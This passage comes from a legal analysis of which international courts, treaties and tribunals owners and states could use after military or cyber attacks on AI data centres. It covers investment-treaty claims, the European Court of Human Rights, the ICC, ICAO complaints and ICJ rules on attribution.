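Military work could still affect the claim. If Bahrain had placed its own military systems in the data centre, or required Amazon to host them, it would have known that it was making the building a more attractive target. Amazon could then argue that Bahrain should have taken more care. If Amazon had accepted military work for the United States without telling Bahrain, Bahrain could argue that it had no reason to expect an attack there and that Amazon had contributed to its own loss. There is no public evidence that these buildings were used for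 military work.

Separating military and civilian computing would help settle such arguments. Hickey and colleagues recommend that companies route military work through separate infrastructure where they can, but acknowledge that this is often not feasible. Different customers' work may run on the same machines, separated only by software.

### Owning the data centre through a third country

Investment treaties usually define a company's nationality by where it is incorporated, so an owner whose home state has no treaty with the host can sometimes get protection by holding the facility through a subsidiary in a country that does. An American company, for example, could hold its data centre in the UAE through a British subsidiary, which could rely on Britain's treaty with the UAE. For a facility in Bahrain, the options for incorporating the subsidiary include Britain, China, Malaysia and Egypt,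 whose treaties with Bahrain UNCTAD lists as in force.

An investment treaty between Bahrain and the UAE may offer another route. The two governments signed it in February 2024, and Bahrain ratified it in March 2025. But it had not yet taken effect when the law firm HSF Kramer described it, and several other investment treaties the UAE had signed were also awaiting ratification.

Some treaties limit this kind of planning. Under Article 12 of the US–Bahrain treaty, a state can deny protection to a company that nationals of a third country own or control, if the company has no substantial business activities where it is incorporated. A Brazilian owner could not rely on a shell company in Delaware to secure treaty protection for its data centre in Bahrain. The owner would have a much stronger case if the American company had its own staff, offices and customers.

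The timing of a company's restructuring also matters. Australia announced in April 2010 that it would require plain packaging for cigarettes. In February 2011, Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a subsidiary in Hong Kong, which had an investment treaty with Australia. The subsidiary began arbitration in November 2011, after parliament had passed the law. In December 2015 the arbitrators unanimously dismissed the case as an abuse of rights. They held that a company may not restructure to gain treaty protection once a specific dispute is reasonably foreseeable, and found that Philip Morris had restructured mainly to bring the claim.

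A data centre owner that restructured years before the war, for tax reasons or as general protection against political risk, should have treaty protection. An owner that restructured after the strikes of March 2026 would have no claim for those strikes, because the new company did not own the building when the drones hit. Its protection against future strikes would be uncertain. Iran threatened US-linked data centres in the region again in late November, so the host state could argue that an owner that moved a data centre under a British company in December was preparing for a claim.

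The owner could reasonably reply that a dispute with the host must be foreseeable, and that an owner who expects another Iranian attack does not necessarily expect the UAE to be careless about it. In the Philip Morris case, by contrast, the government whose law caused the loss was also the respondent. The reply would be weaker if the owner had already accused the host of failing to protect the site.

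### When the attacker can be the respondent

Iran and Bahrain have a bilateral investment treaty. Two Iranian banks used it to win more than €200 million from Bahrain in 2021, after Bahrain closed a bank they partly owned. But the treaty protects each country's investors only in the other country's territory, so it does not protect a building in Bahrain against Iran.

A company may be able to bring a treaty claim against the attacking state if that state takes over the land under the facility. Russia seized Crimea in early 2014 and declared it part of Russia. Ukrainian companies that had lost property there brought claims under the 1998 investment treaty between Ukraine and Russia, which protects investments by each country's companies in the other's territory. The companies had invested while Ukraine controlled Crimea, and Ukraine still regards it as Ukrainian. They argued that Russia had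 to respect the treaty there because it now controlled the peninsula and governed it as its own.

Several tribunals accepted this. They treated Russia's control of Crimea and its claim to the territory as enough for the treaty to apply, without deciding who was entitled to Crimea. Russia at first refused to take part and said that the treaty could not be a basis for these cases. It later asked the Swiss courts to annul two of the rulings, but in 2018 Switzerland's highest court upheld the arbitrators' jurisdiction and rejected the argument that the treaty covered only investments that had been in Russian territory from the start.

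The largest award went to Naftogaz, Ukraine's state-owned energy company, which had lost gas fields, drilling rigs and other property. Naftogaz began its case in 2016. The arbitrators held Russia liable in 2019 and ordered it in April 2023 to pay about $5 billion, including interest. In November 2023 a tribunal ordered Russia to pay about $267 million to DTEK Krymenergo, which had run Crimea's power distribution network. This smaller award is closer to the subject of AI facilities because it concerned electricity.

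An owner of AI facilities could use the same reasoning if an invading state kept what it captured. If China took control of Taiwan and confiscated a German-owned plant that makes materials for chips, the owner could seek arbitration under China's investment treaty with Germany. China could hardly argue that the plant was outside its territory, since it already regards Taiwan as its own. An American owner would not have this option, because the United States and China have no investment treaty. A Taiwanese company would also need to use another treaty, probably through a foreign subsidiary that had owned the plant before the threat arose.

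The claim would be for taking the plant, not for bombing it. If a Chinese missile destroyed the building before any troops arrived, the Crimean awards would not help the owner, because China would not yet have controlled the land. A claim would also be harder if an army occupied a data centre for two weeks, removed the processors and left, because the Crimean tribunals dealt with lasting control of a territory that Russia had formally absorbed. The owner could argue that the processors were now in the attacking state, but the owner had never invested there.

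### Claims between the two governments

Most investment treaties also let one government take the other to arbitration over what the treaty means or how it applies. Article 10 of the US–Bahrain treaty requires the two governments to try diplomacy first. Each then appoints one arbitrator, and those two choose a chairman from a third country. Unless the governments agree otherwise, they must finish all written arguments and hearings within six months of the chairman's selection, and the arbitrators must decide within the next two months, which is much faster than the ICJ.

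The United States could use this procedure to ask whether the war-loss clause excludes claims for lack of care, and the answer would matter to every American investor in Bahrain. The US government might not want to, because it would be accusing an ally of failing to stop attacks that Iran launched in response to American and Israeli ones. Amazon can decide for itself whether to bring a claim, but it too may prefer to negotiate, because it wants to keep the government's business.

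A clause that lets states ask arbitrators to interpret an investment treaty would rarely help a struck state against its attacker. Bahrain could use one only if its investment treaty with Iran contained it, and the dispute would still have to concern investments that the treaty protects. As with claims by companies, a data centre in Bahrain would not qualify unless Iran had taken over the land.

### Collecting the money

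An investor that wins must still collect the money from the losing state. An award under the ICSID Convention is easier to enforce because national courts cannot review the merits. The losing state can ask an ICSID committee to annul the award on a few grounds, such as a serious breach of procedure. Unless the committee annuls it, every state that is party to the convention must enforce payment as if its own courts had ordered it.

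Other awards normally fall under the New York Convention of 1958, which has more than 170 parties. A court can refuse to enforce an award on limited grounds, such as the arbitrators' lack of jurisdiction, and courts at the arbitration's legal seat can annul it. Libya has both opposed enforcement and sought annulment. National courts upheld the Cengiz award, according to UNCTAD. Libya Herald's *Loses appeal against subsidiary of Austrian construction company Strabag* (2022) reports that Libya also lost an appeal in Washington over the Strabag award.

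The Crimean awards have met more resistance. Oschadbank, a Ukrainian state-owned bank, won more than $1 billion from Russia in 2018. A Paris court annulled that award in 2021 because it thought the bank's investment was too old for the treaty to cover. France's highest court overturned the annulment in December 2022 and sent the case back. Russia also challenged the Naftogaz award in the Dutch courts.

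An investor whose award survives these challenges still cannot seize everything the state owns. Most countries protect embassies, military equipment and other property that a foreign state uses for government purposes, and central bank reserves often have special protection. The investor therefore has to find commercial property in a country whose courts will allow its sale. In late 2024 Finnish authorities seized Russian state property worth tens of millions of euros at Naftogaz's request, a small fraction of the $5 billion that a tribunal had ordered Russia to pay.

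Amazon would probably find it easier to collect from Bahrain. The treaty requires Bahrain to carry out an award without delay and to provide for its enforcement in Bahraini territory. Bahrain also wants foreign companies to keep building there, and refusing to pay one of the largest would discourage the others. However, Bahrain would be paying for its own lack of care, and could recover that money from Iran only if Iran agreed or Bahrain found a court with jurisdiction.

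## The European Court of Human Rights and the International Criminal Court

An investment treaty usually lets a company sue only the state that hosts its data centre. A company can sue the attacking state at the European Court of Human Rights if that state is a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. Prosecutors at the International Criminal Court (ICC) can charge the people who ordered the strike. Neither court normally hears claims between states over the use of force, so a case has to concern the harm the strike did to people and property.

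### Who can sue in Strasbourg

The Convention binds the 46 members of the Council of Europe, and any state that joins it accepts the court's jurisdiction automatically. Under Article 33, any party can bring a case against another over any alleged breach. Under Article 34, individuals and private organisations, including companies, can sue a party directly, wherever they come from. If France bombed a data centre in Dubai, an American company that owned it could apply to the court, but the UAE could not, because it is not a party.

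The United Kingdom, France and Türkiye are the parties to the Convention most likely to carry out such a strike, since all three have bombed targets abroad in recent years. Russia ceased to be a party on 16 September 2022, so the court can judge only what Russia did before that date.

A private claimant normally has to try the attacking state's own courts first and then apply within four months of the final decision. A government does not have to try those courts first if it complains of an "administrative practice", meaning a pattern of violations that the attacking state tolerates. The court can act quickly at the start. Georgia applied on 11 August 2008, during its war with Russia, and the next day the court's president called on both governments to respect the Convention. The judgment, *Case of Georgia v. Russia (II)* (2021), came more than 12 years later.

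### Does a state have jurisdiction over the people it bombs?

Article 1 requires each party to secure the Convention's rights to everyone "within their jurisdiction". Jurisdiction here means a state's authority over people or territory, not a court's power to decide a case. A state has that authority on its own soil. The claimant's main difficulty is showing that the state also has authority over people it attacks from the air in another country.

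The first ruling on this concerned a NATO strike on the headquarters of Serbian state television in Belgrade, a building quite like a data centre. A missile hit it just after 2 a.m. on 23 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, destroying the master control room and killing 16 people. Relatives of the dead and a survivor sued 17 NATO members, including Britain, France and Türkiye. They argued that NATO controlled the airspace almost completely, and that a state's duties should be proportionate to its control.

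The judges unanimously refused to hear *Bankovic and Others v. Belgium and 16 Other States* (2001). They said the relatives' argument would bring anyone a state harmed, anywhere in the world, within that state's jurisdiction, which would leave the words of Article 1 without a purpose.

Later judgments made exceptions, giving a state jurisdiction over people its agents take into custody abroad and victims they target at close range. In 2021 the court held Russia responsible for the poisoning of the former spy Alexander Litvinenko in London. But governments have continued to rely on *Banković* in cases about air attacks. Strasbourg Observers (2021) reports that Germany did so over a strike it had ordered in Afghanistan, and that Britain, France and three Nordic states supported its argument.

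The 2021 judgment on Georgia seemed to exclude bombing altogether. The judges held by 11 votes to 6 that Russia had no jurisdiction over events during the five days of active fighting. They reasoned that when armies fight for control of an area "in a context of chaos", neither side controls the area or the individuals in it. They found that Russia had jurisdiction after the ceasefire and had a duty to investigate deaths from both periods.

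The court changed its position on 9 July 2025 in *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025). It held that Russia had jurisdiction over people affected by its military attacks across Ukraine between 2014 and September 2022, including in places Russia did not control. The court reasoned that the attacks were planned and therefore "wholly at odds with any notion of chaos". It also held that Russia had assumed a degree of responsibility for the people it hit by carrying out the attacks to take and keep Ukrainian territory.

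Britain and France had argued against this result. *The Judgment in Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (Khachatryan, 2025) reports that both wanted jurisdiction to begin only once a state controls the territory or holds the victim. The judges tied their conclusion to attacks meant to seize territory, and they did not overrule *Banković* or the judgment on Georgia. Khachatryan goes further than the judges did, reading the judgment as establishing that launching sustained, organised attacks is enough for jurisdiction.

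The next ruling supports the narrower reading. On 12 August 2008 a missile hit the Georgian town of Gori and killed a Dutch cameraman, Stan Storimans. A Dutch inquiry concluded that the missile was an Iskander, a type that only Russia had. The Dutch government told the court that there had been no chaos at the launch site or in Gori, from which Georgian troops had already withdrawn. In *Case of Storimans-Verhulst and Others v. Russia* (2025), decided three months after the Ukrainian case, seven judges unanimously held that Russia had no jurisdiction over the strike. They said that the Ukrainian ruling concerned a different war, and that the court had already considered this incident when it judged the war in Georgia.

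The court did find that Russia had failed to investigate the death. For that failure, it awarded €10,000 jointly to the cameraman's widow and two children, and €10,000 to each of two injured journalists. It refused compensation for lost earnings and medical costs because the failure to investigate had not caused those losses. If the owner of a bombed data centre won only on the failure to investigate, they could not expect the court to award compensation for the building.

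### A single raid, a break-in and a cyberattack

Suppose Britain destroyed a data centre in another European country with one missile, to stop a rival from training an AI model. Unless Britain was trying to take territory, the owner would probably lose in the European Court of Human Rights. The owner would stress that the raid was carefully planned and that there was no fighting nearby. This argument is reasonable, and the Gori ruling does not fully settle it, because the judges there were following an earlier decision on the same war. But the strike in *Banković* was also a planned attack on one building far from any ground battle.

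A state that sent saboteurs into the building would be easier to sue. On 18 June 2026, the European Court of Human Rights ruled on the killing of a wounded officer during fighting in Nagorno-Karabakh. SUD.UA's *The state is responsible for the actions of its servicemen* (2026) reports that neither side controlled the area, but the judges found that Azerbaijan had jurisdiction because its soldiers had physical power over the officer. If agents tied up the night guards before wrecking the processors, the guards would very likely fall within the attacking state's jurisdiction, but it is less certain that the absent owner would.

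In a cyberattack, by contrast, the state may have acted on its own territory. In 2023 the court let two people living abroad complain about British surveillance because the alleged interception and searching of their communications took place in Britain. A facility's owner could argue that sending malware from a British office is also an act on British soil. Britain would answer that the damage happened where the machines stood. Britain's argument seems stronger, since the court in the surveillance case treated interference with property as happening where the property is.

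Some human rights bodies outside Europe take a wider view of when a state owes duties to people abroad. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, thinks a state owes them a duty if its actions affect their right to life in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way. This would cover many air strikes. But the committee is not a court, and the Covenant does not protect property, so they offer little to the owner of a building that was empty when it was hit.

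### An unmanned building at night

If a missile destroyed a data centre with nobody inside, the obvious claim would be under Article 1 of the Convention's first protocol, which protects property. In the Ukrainian case, the judges found that Russia had violated this article by damaging homes, businesses and privately owned energy facilities. They assessed Russia's conduct against the law of war and considered only attacks that broke it. An attacking state could therefore defend itself by showing that the data centre was a lawful military target, and the court has not decided how it would treat an attack on such a target.

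The right to life can also apply when nobody dies. The judges held that Russia's unlawful attacks violated this right even when a particular attack killed or injured no one, because indiscriminate fire and attacks on residential areas and civilian infrastructure put lives at risk. A claimant could use this reasoning if the data centre stood beside a block of flats, or if technicians normally worked there at night but happened to be absent. The argument would be weak if the site was isolated and the attacker had watched it for days to make sure it was empty.

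The loss of data might raise two further claims. People whose medical records or family photographs existed only on the destroyed machines could claim that the attack interfered with their private life. The publisher of a news site that went offline could rely on freedom of expression, as the relatives in *Banković* tried to do. The court has never decided either kind of claim in a case about a bombed building, and each claimant would still have to fall within the attacking state's jurisdiction.

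None of this would produce a ruling on the ban on the use of force. Khachatryan notes that neither Ukraine nor the Netherlands asked for one, and the judges did not address the question. Compensation is also uncertain, as the court postponed its decision on it in the Ukrainian case. In cases between states, the court awards money for the benefit of individual victims, so a government whose own data centre was destroyed would struggle to recover the cost.

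### War crimes at the ICC

The ICC tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. It can try a war crime if the accused is a national of a member state or the crime took place on a member's territory. A commander from a non-member country can therefore face charges for bombing a member state.

A non-member can also accept the court's jurisdiction for a particular situation, including past events. Munim's *US-Israeli attack against Iran* gives the example of Ukraine, which in April 2014 accepted jurisdiction over crimes committed between November 2013 and February 2014. It later extended its acceptance with no end date.

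In March and June 2024 the ICC issued arrest warrants for former Russian defence minister Sergei Shoigu and three senior officers over missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity network. Russia was not a member of the court, and Ukraine did not join until January 2025. The charges include directing attacks at civilian objects and causing excessive harm to civilians or civilian property. Of the ICC's cases, these are the most similar to an attack on an AI facility, and they would be especially relevant if a strike hit the facility's power supply.

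The table shows which states belong to each system.

| State | Bound by the European Convention | Member of the ICC |
|---|---|---|
| United States, China, India, Israel, Iran | No | No |
| Russia | Not since 16 September 2022 | No |
| UAE, Bahrain, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Oman | No | No |
| Jordan | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom, France, Germany, Netherlands, Ireland | Yes | Yes |
| Türkiye | Yes | No |
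| Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia, Brazil | No | Yes |
| Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia | No | No |

The UAE and Bahrain signed the ICC's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, in 2000 but never ratified it. Each could still accept the court's jurisdiction over the strikes of March 2026, and Iranian commanders could then face charges even though Iran is not a member. A legal consultant quoted in The Law Reporters' *From Missile Spillover to International Courts* (2026) thought the ICC would be marginal without a referral from the Security Council, overlooking this option. If Iran hit a data centre in Jordan, which is a member, the court would have jurisdiction without any special acceptance.

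Even after a state accepts the court's jurisdiction, the prosecutor would need the judges' permission to investigate, unless a member state referred the matter. The prosecutor would then have to prove that the accused deliberately attacked a civilian building, or launched an attack expecting civilian harm that was clearly excessive compared with the military advantage. Iran says that Amazon's data centres served American intelligence. A commander who honestly believed that could have a defence to the first charge even if it was untrue.

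The ICC can convict someone of an attack even if nobody died. In 2016 it convicted Ahmad al-Faqi al-Mahdi, a member of an Islamist armed group, of attacking historic and religious buildings in Timbuktu, Mali, and sentenced him to nine years in prison. But the judges considered crimes against property generally less grave than crimes against people, and the court can reject a case that is not grave enough, so it might not hear a case about an attack on one empty commercial building. War crimes also require an armed conflict, so covert sabotage between states at peace could fall outside the court's jurisdiction.

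A government cannot accept jurisdiction only over its enemy. If the UAE accepted jurisdiction, the prosecutor could also examine the conduct of Emirati and American forces there. Iran could accept jurisdiction over the reported bombing of data centres in Tehran, but doing so would expose the Revolutionary Guards to investigation for their own crimes in the war.

Iran might have another argument if the attackers had launched a strike from Jordan, an ICC member. In 2018 ICC judges held that they could examine the deportation of the Rohingya minority from Myanmar, a non-member, because the crime was completed in Bangladesh, a member. By similar reasoning, a strike launched from Jordan against Tehran would have taken place partly on a member's territory, whatever the pilot's nationality.

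Governments also have to consider how the United States would react. Munim points out that it sanctioned ICC judges and prosecutors after the court issued warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister.

### Why aggression is different

Aggression is the charge that would concern the decision to attack itself. It applies only to people who control or direct a state's political or military action, and only to a manifest violation of the UN Charter. The ICC has had jurisdiction over it since July 2018 but has never opened an investigation into it.

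The International Criminal Court's jurisdiction over aggression is much narrower than its jurisdiction over war crimes. Without a Security Council referral, the court cannot try aggression committed by a non-member's nationals or on a non-member's territory, even if the struck state specially accepts its jurisdiction. Even between members, both states must have ratified the amendments on aggression, and only 49 of 125 had done so as of July 2025. The court therefore cannot try the leaders of the United States, Israel, Iran, China or Russia for aggression unless the Council refers the case, which any permanent member can veto.

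In April 2025 Costa Rica, Germany, Sierra Leone, Slovenia and Vanuatu proposed to bring the rules on the ICC's jurisdiction over aggression closer to those for war crimes. Under their text, reproduced in the Assembly of States Parties' *The review of the amendments on the crime of aggression* (2025), the court would have jurisdiction if either the struck state or the accused's home state had accepted its jurisdiction over aggression. A non-member could accept by declaration. On 9 July 2025 the ICC's members postponed the proposal. They will review progress in 2027 and consider the proposal at a special session in 2029.

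GIPA's *Outcome of the Special Session*, written by campaigners for the change, blames France, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and Japan for blocking progress. According to the resolution, some members regard the present rules as a balance that governments agreed in 2010 and confirmed in 2017. Bardelle (2025), in *A Historic Chance Missed*, says the effort has stalled for now.

An amendment adopted in 2029 might not apply to the strikes of 2026. Munim thinks Iran could argue that aggression was already a crime at the time, so the amendment would change only the procedure. The defendants would answer that the Rome Statute expressly exempted them when they acted, which seems a strong reply.

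Munim also suggests a special tribunal like the one that Ukraine and the Council of Europe agreed to create in June 2025. The Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, a group of 57 states, might sponsor one for Iran. But its members include the Gulf monarchies that Iran attacked, which would be unlikely to support a tribunal that examined only the attacks on Iran. Such a tribunal could try absent defendants, but might be unable to try a head of state until they left office.

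### What a conviction would give the struck state

A conviction at the ICC would establish that a named person committed a crime. The struck state could use the court's findings and the evidence in negotiations or before another court, but it would not get a judgment against the attacking state, because the ICC tries only individuals.

The ICC can order a convicted person to pay reparations, but few commanders could afford to rebuild a data centre. Its rules also exclude most companies from reparations, because an organisation counts as a victim only if the crime harmed property used for purposes such as religion, education, science, charity or health care. A university whose supercomputer was damaged would probably qualify, but the owner of an ordinary commercial cloud site would not. In the Timbuktu case, the judges set al-Mahdi's liability at €2.7 million, mainly for the benefit of the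 local community, and awarded Mali a symbolic one euro.

The court also cannot try a defendant who is absent. Member states must arrest a suspect who enters their territory, so a warrant restricts where a commander can travel. A general who stays in Iran, Russia or the United States can avoid trial for as long as the government there refuses to hand him over.

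## Which routes are open between particular states

A struck state's chances of reaching a court depend mainly on who attacked it and which treaties the two states share. The table shows which routes are open between seven pairs of states. It splits two of the pairs because the answer varies within each. The attacks are hypothetical except for the strikes of 2026.

The table covers physical damage to an ordinary commercial AI facility by aircraft, drones, missiles or saboteurs. "Open" means the attacking state has already given consent that would cover a claim about the attack. "Arguable" means the claim fits only some versions of the facts, faces a serious objection, or requires the struck state to take a further step first, such as accepting a court's jurisdiction. The law of the sea column applies only to cables and offshore facilities. The ICC column concerns charging individuals with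 war crimes.

| Attacking state → struck state | ICJ, optional clause | ICJ, treaty clause | Aviation (ICAO Council) | Law of the sea | Claims tribunal or investment treaty | European Court of Human Rights | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran → UAE, Bahrain | Closed | Closed | Arguable | Closed | Closed | Closed | Arguable |
| United States → Iran | Closed | Closed | Arguable | Closed | Arguable | Closed | Arguable |
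| Israel → Iran | Closed | Closed | Arguable | Closed | Closed | Closed | Arguable |
| United States ↔ China | Closed | Closed | Arguable | Closed | Closed | Closed | Arguable |
| China → Taiwan | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed | Arguable | Closed | Closed |
| China → Japan | Closed | Closed | Arguable | Arguable | Closed | Closed | Open |
| Russia → Netherlands or Finland | Closed | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Closed | Closed | Open |
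| India ↔ Pakistan | Closed | Closed | Arguable | Arguable | Closed | Closed | Arguable |
| United Kingdom → Netherlands | Arguable | Open | Arguable | Arguable | Closed | Arguable | Open |

The table leaves out WTO panels and claims against the host state or an ally of the attacker.

### Iran, the Gulf states and the United States

The best route for the UAE and Bahrain against Iran is a complaint to the ICAO Council that Iranian military drones entered their airspace without permission. Iran would first object that the Chicago Convention does not restrict it in wartime. Russia's pending appeal over Flight MH17 may show how strong that objection is.

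The UAE might also consider the convention against racial discrimination, under which Georgia obtained an interim order in 2008. Iran and the UAE both appear to accept its court clause. Bahrain does not, because it requires "the express consent of all the parties to the dispute" in each case, according to the United Nations Treaty Series' *International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination* (1990). But in 2021, in a case Qatar had brought against it, the UAE persuaded the ICJ that the convention does not cover different treatment based on current nationality. Hitting a building because Americans own it would, at most, be discrimination of that kind.

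*Legal vs political neutrality* (2026), a commentary in Dawn by a former Pakistani law minister, suggests that Iran stayed out of the law of the sea convention to keep its freedom of action in the Strait of Hormuz during a conflict like this one.

The Gulf governments seem to be preparing for negotiations more than for a trial. *The Non-Financial Benefits of Bahrain's Demands for Compensation*, from the Bahraini research centre Derasat, describes a letter to the Security Council as the eleventh in a series and says that Bahrain wants to establish Iran's liability early. *GCC demands Iran pay full compensation for attacks on Gulf states* (Massoud, 2026) reports that the bloc's head told the Council in November that any agreement with Tehran must address the Gulf's security concerns. This fits what a legal consultant predicted to The Law Reporters in March, that formal protests and the preservation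 of evidence would come before any lawsuit.

Iran is also building a record of its claims. In March its UN ambassador demanded compensation from the UAE for letting the United States use Emirati territory, according to an Iranian report relayed by Reuters (2026).

Iran's best route against the United States is the Claims Tribunal. The United States would first object that its pledge not to intervene is only political. Iran might also wait and never get a ruling. Doughty Street Chambers reports that Charles Brower, a former American judge of the Tribunal, suggested in 2023 that the two governments settle their old contract cases all at once. Such a settlement could easily include Iran's newer claim too.

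Iran has few routes to the ICJ now that the Treaty of Amity has ended. It might base a case over Soleimani's killing on the Protected Persons Convention, but the convention would not cover the killing of Iran's supreme leader in Tehran, because it protects heads of state only while they are abroad.

Iran could complain to the ICAO Council about unauthorised Israeli military flights, but Israel would probably raise the same wartime objection that Iran would raise against the UAE. Iran would also have to litigate against a state it does not recognise. Israel has opted out of the court clause in the racial discrimination convention, according to the compilation *Reservations and Declarations*.

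The United States has Iran's problem in reverse. An Iranian judicial official quoted by Israel National News said that Iran had seized some American assets and ships under court orders. If any of these belonged to the US government, Iran's declaration covers a dispute over the seizure, but the United States cannot use that declaration because it has none of its own.

### China against the United States, Taiwan and Japan

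Neither the United States nor China could take the other to the ICJ over an attack on a data centre, because both have stayed out of the optional clause and opted out of the main conventions. This protects each from being sued but also prevents it from suing. A complaint about a military flight is again the best route. It would work better after a single peacetime bombing raid than after a missile strike, because the state that fired the missile would first object that no aircraft had entered the other's airspace. If the target was a computing satellite, the Space Liability Convention could lead to a claims commission, but the commission could only make a recommendation.

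Taiwan has the fewest options in the table, although an attack on its chip factories would probably damage AI development more than any other attack considered here. It is not a party to the ICJ's Statute or a member of ICAO. But it joined the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a separate customs territory, so it could request a panel against China over the interruption of its chip exports. China would first invoke the security exception, and even if Taiwan won, it would not be compensated for a destroyed factory.

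Foreign owners would be better placed to bring a claim if China took control of the island and kept their property. A Japanese owner could invoke the investment agreement that China, Japan and South Korea signed in 2012. China would probably object first that it did not control the territory when the owner invested, but the Crimean tribunals rejected that objection.

Japan's best route depends on the target. It could go to the ICAO Council after an air raid on a data centre. If a Chinese ship cut a cable, Japan could start an arbitration under the law of the sea convention, and China would reply that the cutting was a military activity.

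In their 1978 peace and friendship treaty, Japan and China promise to settle disputes peacefully and to refrain from using force. Iran's treaty with the United States lacked such a specific commitment. The promise covers the attack, but the treaty has no court clause, so Japan has no court that can enforce it. The ICC could charge a Chinese commander with a war crime committed on Japanese territory, though the first difficulty would be arresting the commander.

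### Russia against the Netherlands or Finland

The Netherlands and Finland have two of the broadest acceptances of the ICJ's jurisdiction in Europe. The Dutch Treaty Database shows that Finland's covers any dispute about events since 25 June 1958. These acceptances don't give the court jurisdiction over Russia, which has never made a declaration accepting it.

The best route after an air or drone attack would be the ICAO Council, where the Netherlands has already won a ruling against Russia over Flight MH17. Russia would again object that the Chicago Convention does not apply to armed conflict. That objection would be weaker for a single raid on a country with which Russia was not at war than it is for the conflict in eastern Ukraine.

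If Russian agents planted a bomb, either country could go to the ICJ under the Terrorist Bombings Convention, after negotiation and an offer of arbitration. It would have to answer the argument that the convention covers a state's failure to prevent and punish bombings, not bombings by the state itself. For a cable in the Baltic or the North Sea, Annex VII arbitration is the better choice, though Russia would call secret cable-cutting a military activity.

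### India and Pakistan

The exclusions in their declarations prevent India and Pakistan from using the optional clause against each other after a strike.

India and Pakistan have an old precedent at ICAO. In early 1971 hijackers took an Indian airliner to Lahore, and India then closed its airspace to Pakistani aircraft. Pakistan complained to the ICAO Council. India objected that the aviation treaties were no longer in operation between the two countries, partly because of their 1965 war. In August 1972 the ICJ held by 14 votes to 2 that the Council could hear the complaint, because a state cannot escape a jurisdiction clause just by declaring the treaty suspended. A country whose data centre was bombed could therefore complain to the Council about the intruding aircraft, and could cite the 1972 judgment against the likely first objection, that the treaties were no longer in operation.

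A separate agreement between India and Pakistan would become relevant if an AI facility in either country had its own reactor. In December 1988 the two states agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of these installations every January. The agreement gives no court the power to rule on a violation.

If a saboteur is captured, the saboteur's government might reach the ICJ more easily than the state that was attacked. In 2017 India sued Pakistan over Kulbhushan Jadhav, an Indian whom a Pakistani military court had sentenced to death for espionage and sabotage. India relied on a protocol to the convention on consular relations. In 2019 the Court found that Pakistan had wrongly denied Jadhav contact with Indian officials. The protocol did not give the Court power to decide whether India had sent a saboteur.

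### The United Kingdom against the Netherlands

This is the only pair in the table in which the struck state could ask a court to rule on the use of force itself. The best route is the European Convention for the Peaceful Settlement of Disputes, which binds both countries.

Suppose British forces destroyed a Dutch data centre. The Dutch government could send the British government a note the same day, then apply to the ICJ within the week and ask for an order against further attacks. Britain's first objection would probably be that English courts should hear the case before the ICJ does. The Dutch government could answer that those courts cannot settle the dispute because they are generally unwilling to judge British military operations against another state.

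The optional clause is a less safe route than the European convention. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, the Dutch declaration poses no obstacle, since its only limit is that the events must have happened within the hundred years before filing. The British declaration requires six months' notice and excludes any dispute that is "substantially the same" as one already submitted to the Court. If the Netherlands filed under the European convention at once and lost on jurisdiction, it could not expect to try again under the optional clause. It could instead wait six months and plead both, but it would have no interim order during those months, when it would need one most. Filing at once seems the better choice, because the objection about English courts is weak.

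### If hackers did the same damage

Suppose instead that hackers working from abroad enter the building's control systems, shut off the cooling and destroy the processors, and the government behind them denies any involvement.

If the strike is a cyber operation, most of the routes marked "arguable" in the table are closed. There is no intruding aircraft for the ICAO Council to consider, the Terrorist Bombings Convention does not cover malware, and the Cybercrime Convention is not in force. The ICC route requires an armed conflict, and lawyers disagree about whether a single destructive cyber operation between states at peace is enough to start one.

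The Netherlands could still bring its claim against Britain, since the European convention covers legal disputes whatever weapon was used. Iran could still make its argument at the Claims Tribunal, because the United States pledged not to intervene either politically or militarily, but it would have to prove who was behind the operation.

Claims under the law of the sea are still possible if the hackers disabled something offshore, such as the wind farm that powers an undersea data centre. A covert operation may help such a claim, because hacking by a civilian agency is harder to call a military activity than a naval strike is. If the hackers instead disabled an ordinary data centre on land, Japan, Finland, the UAE, Bahrain, India, Pakistan, China and the United States would have no realistic way to bring the attacking state before an international court. Taiwan's only route would be the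 WTO.

### How the ICJ decides who was responsible

A state that still has a route must then prove who carried out the operation and connect those people to the respondent government, and the ICJ has been strict about both.

In the Corfu Channel case, Britain alleged that two Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's help. Its main witness was a former Yugoslav naval officer who said he had seen the ships loading mines. In 1949 the Court held that the evidence was not certain enough for such a serious charge.

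But because Britain could not investigate freely on Albanian territory, the judges allowed it to rely more on indirect evidence, provided that the inferences left "no room for reasonable doubt". Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and naval experts whom the Court sent there concluded that lookouts on the coast would have noticed ships laying mines. The judges inferred that Albania must have known about the minefield, and this was enough to make it responsible for failing to warn shipping.

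A victim of hacking is in a similar position, because the best evidence is on computers in the attacking state. If the victim broke into those computers to trace the malware, it could point out that the Court used as evidence the mines Britain recovered in its unlawful sweep of the channel. But the Court has set no general rule on unlawfully obtained evidence, and the attacking state could complain about the break-in, as Albania did about the minesweeping.

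*Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007) makes it harder to hold a government responsible for hackers it has hired. Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide during the war of 1992 to 1995. The Court held that exceptionally grave charges need "fully conclusive" evidence, and applied the same standard to the link between the killers and the state. Serbia had paid for much of the Bosnian Serb army's needs, including some officers' salaries, but this did not make the Srebrenica massacre Serbia's act. Bosnia had to show either that the killers were completely dependent on Serbia or that Serbia had directed or effectively controlled the operation in which the crimes took place.

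Under that test, the claimant would need something like an order to attack this data centre, a payment for doing so, or a defector who had taken part. Showing that an intelligence service had employed the hackers before, or that their code resembled the service's, would not be enough. Attribution would be easier if the hackers were themselves officers of the service, because a state is responsible for what its own organs do in their official capacity. American prosecutors made such an allegation in 2020, when they charged six named Russian military intelligence officers over the NotPetya malware and other attacks. An indictment is only an accusation, but the evidence behind it could help a claimant if the government was willing to disclose it.

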